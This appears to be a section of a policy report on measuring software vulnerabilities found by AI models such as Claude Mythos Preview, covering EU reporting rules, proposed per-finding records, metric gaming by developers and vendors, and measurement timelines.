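As adopted in 2024, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026. Most of its other duties start in December 2027. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. The Act therefore doesn't require a manufacturer to report a flaw that a model finds and the manufacturer fixes before any attack, however severe the flaw is.

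After learning of the exploitation, a manufacturer has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They cover the flaw's severity and impact, the fix and any available information about the attacker, but the Act doesn't require manufacturers to name the finder or the model.

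European authorities should therefore get good dates for attacks and fixes, but almost no information about discovery. The reporting duty began five months after the launch of Mythos Preview. If more exploited flaws are reported in autumn 2026, some of the increase may come from vendors reporting attacks they would previously have kept secret.

AI developers have no comparable duty to report the vulnerabilities their models find. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption of critical infrastructure, and California's SB 53 requires reports of critical safety incidents. Finding a flaw in somebody else's software doesn't count as either kind of incident. Gold Eagle doesn't create a duty to report, since K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) describes industry participation as voluntary.

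A government could get much of the missing data without a general law by attaching conditions to early access to AI models. Organisations that get a model before the public would agree to report monthly totals of confirmed, fixed and disclosed flaws. Early access gives them a reason to agree, and there are few enough of them for someone to check the figures.

### A minimum record for each finding

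A short record of each flaw would be enough to calculate nearly all the measures described so far. The last column shows how much of that record anyone can fill in for the Ghost flaw, one of the best-documented cases of the year.

| Field | Who supplies it | Ghost flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Model and exact version | Finder or AI developer | Claude, version not stated |
| Degree of human help, from A0 to A5 | Finder | Not stated |
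| Computing spent on the search | Finder or AI developer | Not stated |
| Date of discovery | Finder | 15 February, from Anthropic's own records |
| Date of report | Finder and maintainer | 15 February |
| Date of first reply | Maintainer | 15 February |
| Date of fix | Maintainer | 16 February |
| Date of publication | Issuer | 18 February (advisory), 20 February (CVE record) |
| Severity according to the reporter | Finder | Not in the CVE record |
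| Severity according to the vendor | Vendor or issuer | 9.4, from GitHub as issuer |
| Outcome | Maintainer | Confirmed and fixed |

The public dates are nearly complete, but the three fields that describe the AI's part are almost empty.

Costs should be recorded for each search, not each flaw, because searches that find nothing also cost money. Suppose a developer spends $20,000 searching one program and finds four flaws, then spends the same on another and finds none. Based on the first search alone, each flaw cost $5,000, but the average across both searches is $10,000. Each flaw's record should include the ID number of the search that found it, and the developer should keep a list of all searches, including those that found nothing.

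Everyone needs to record the outcome of each finding with the same few labels: confirmed and fixed, confirmed and open, real bug but no security problem, duplicate, wrong, or no verdict yet. These labels would show that 36 of curl's 40 rejections were ordinary bugs. Later attacks need a separate, dated entry, because a flaw can still be attacked after it is fixed.

### Secrecy and the work for volunteers

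A register of unfixed flaws would be very useful to attackers who stole it. A regulator can avoid holding one by collecting only totals for unfixed flaws, and the full record of each flaw once its fix is public. Even totals can show attackers where to look, for example if a company with a single product reports one unfixed critical flaw. Publishing only figures that combine at least ten companies would reduce that risk.

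Finders should do most of the paperwork. If maintainers spent five minutes on a form for each of Anthropic's 5,087 reports, it would take them about 424 hours, much of it unpaid. The finder can supply everything except the maintainers' reply, verdict and fix, and a program can read those from labels like the ones curl uses on its public reports.

### What people will do to the numbers

Once a regulator judges companies by a figure, the companies have a reason to influence it. An AI developer that wants to impress customers can scan more code to raise the number of candidate vulnerabilities, or split one flaw into several reports. The same developer may prefer low numbers when a government is deciding whether the model is too dangerous to release, and could postpone searches until after the decision.

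Vendors mostly benefit from low vulnerability counts, and they can lower the count by putting several flaws into one CVE record or fixing flaws silently. A patch-rate target can also tempt them to reject open reports. For example, a vendor that has fixed 60 of 100 reported flaws within 90 days has a patch rate of 60%. If it then rejects 20 of the open reports and drops them from the calculation, the rate rises to 75% with no additional fixes.

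Publishing the share of reports rejected next to the patch rate would make this visible, but wouldn't show whether the rejections were justified. An outside engineer would need to check a random sample of them, perhaps 50 a year for a large vendor. The same engineer could also look for silent fixes.

It is probably best not to rank vendors by their number of vulnerabilities, because doing so would penalize companies like wolfSSL that search their own code thoroughly and publish what they find. A regulator could instead rank vendors by how completely they fill in their records, which is easy to check and hard to fake.

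### When to take the readings

Different measures become available at different times. The report should count time from the first day that anyone outside the AI developer can use the model, even if the public launch comes later.

| Days after first access | What to measure |
|---|---|
| 30 | Old and new model on the same code; confirmed share of a random sample of candidates; replies from maintainers |
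| 90 | Share fixed within 30 days, for reports from the first two months; CVE records and their severity |
| 180 | Share fixed within 90 days, for reports from the first three months; firms with access compared with firms without it |
| 270 | Share attacked within 90 days, for CVE records from the first three months |

The last reading comes at 270 days to leave time for late evidence of attacks. The four dates for Mythos Preview, counted from the launch on 7 April, are 7 May, 6 July and 4 October 2026, and 2 January 2027. Counting from the partners' first access in March would make each date a few weeks earlier.

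A regulator should publish its choices before the first reading. Otherwise somebody can always find a measure that supports the conclusion they want. Chance alone would produce one often enough: with 20 independent measures that each have a 5% risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one false alarm is 64%. The choices to fix in advance are:

- the rule for calling a flaw AI-found;
- the data source, the treatment of rejected records and the order in which to use severity scores;
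- the set of issuers and the comparison firms;
- the programs, tools and computing budget for comparing models on the same code;
- the main measure for each question, and how large a change would justify action.

A forecast of total CVE records is a poor threshold for action. In an article of 24 September, Mascellino cited a projection of 96,000 records for 2026, and the total passed that number in mid-November.

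### One page for Claude Mythos Preview

This is roughly what a first report on the model could contain in December 2026. Rows with an asterisk may include flaws that other Claude models found.

| Measure | Best current figure | Quality of the evidence | Missing piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates in open-source code | 23,019 by 22 May | Good as a count, poor as a measure of ability | Computing spent; duplicates |
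| Real flaws among reviewed serious candidates | 91% of 1,752 | Fair; not a random sample | Random sample from each severity band |
| Confirmed as both real and serious | 62% of the same 1,752 | Fair | Blind scoring alongside human finds |
| Advantage over other models | About 8 times as many Firefox bugs in April | Weak; computing not equal | Same code and same budget |
| CVE records credited to Anthropic* | 442 by 9 November | Good as a minimum | Model version in each credit |
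| Effect on disclosures | About +120% at 13 firms; estimates from +40% to +210% | Fair; other models overlap | Staged access in random order |
| Serious flaws found by partners | More than 10,000 in the first month | Weak; unclear who found and checked them | Monthly totals from each partner |
| Reports with a reply* | 71% of 5,087 | Fair | Dates and project size |
| Patch rate* | 12% overall, 25% for reviewed reports | Fair; many reports are recent | Share fixed within 90 days |
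| Time to fix | No sound figure | Poor; published average covers only fixed flaws | Dates of reports still open |
| Fixes installed by users | No figure | None | Update data from vendors |
| Flaws used in attacks* | 2 of 442 | Weak; few cases and short follow-up | Longer follow-up; similar flaws found by people |
| Flaws still undiscovered | No estimate | None | Two independent searches of the same code |
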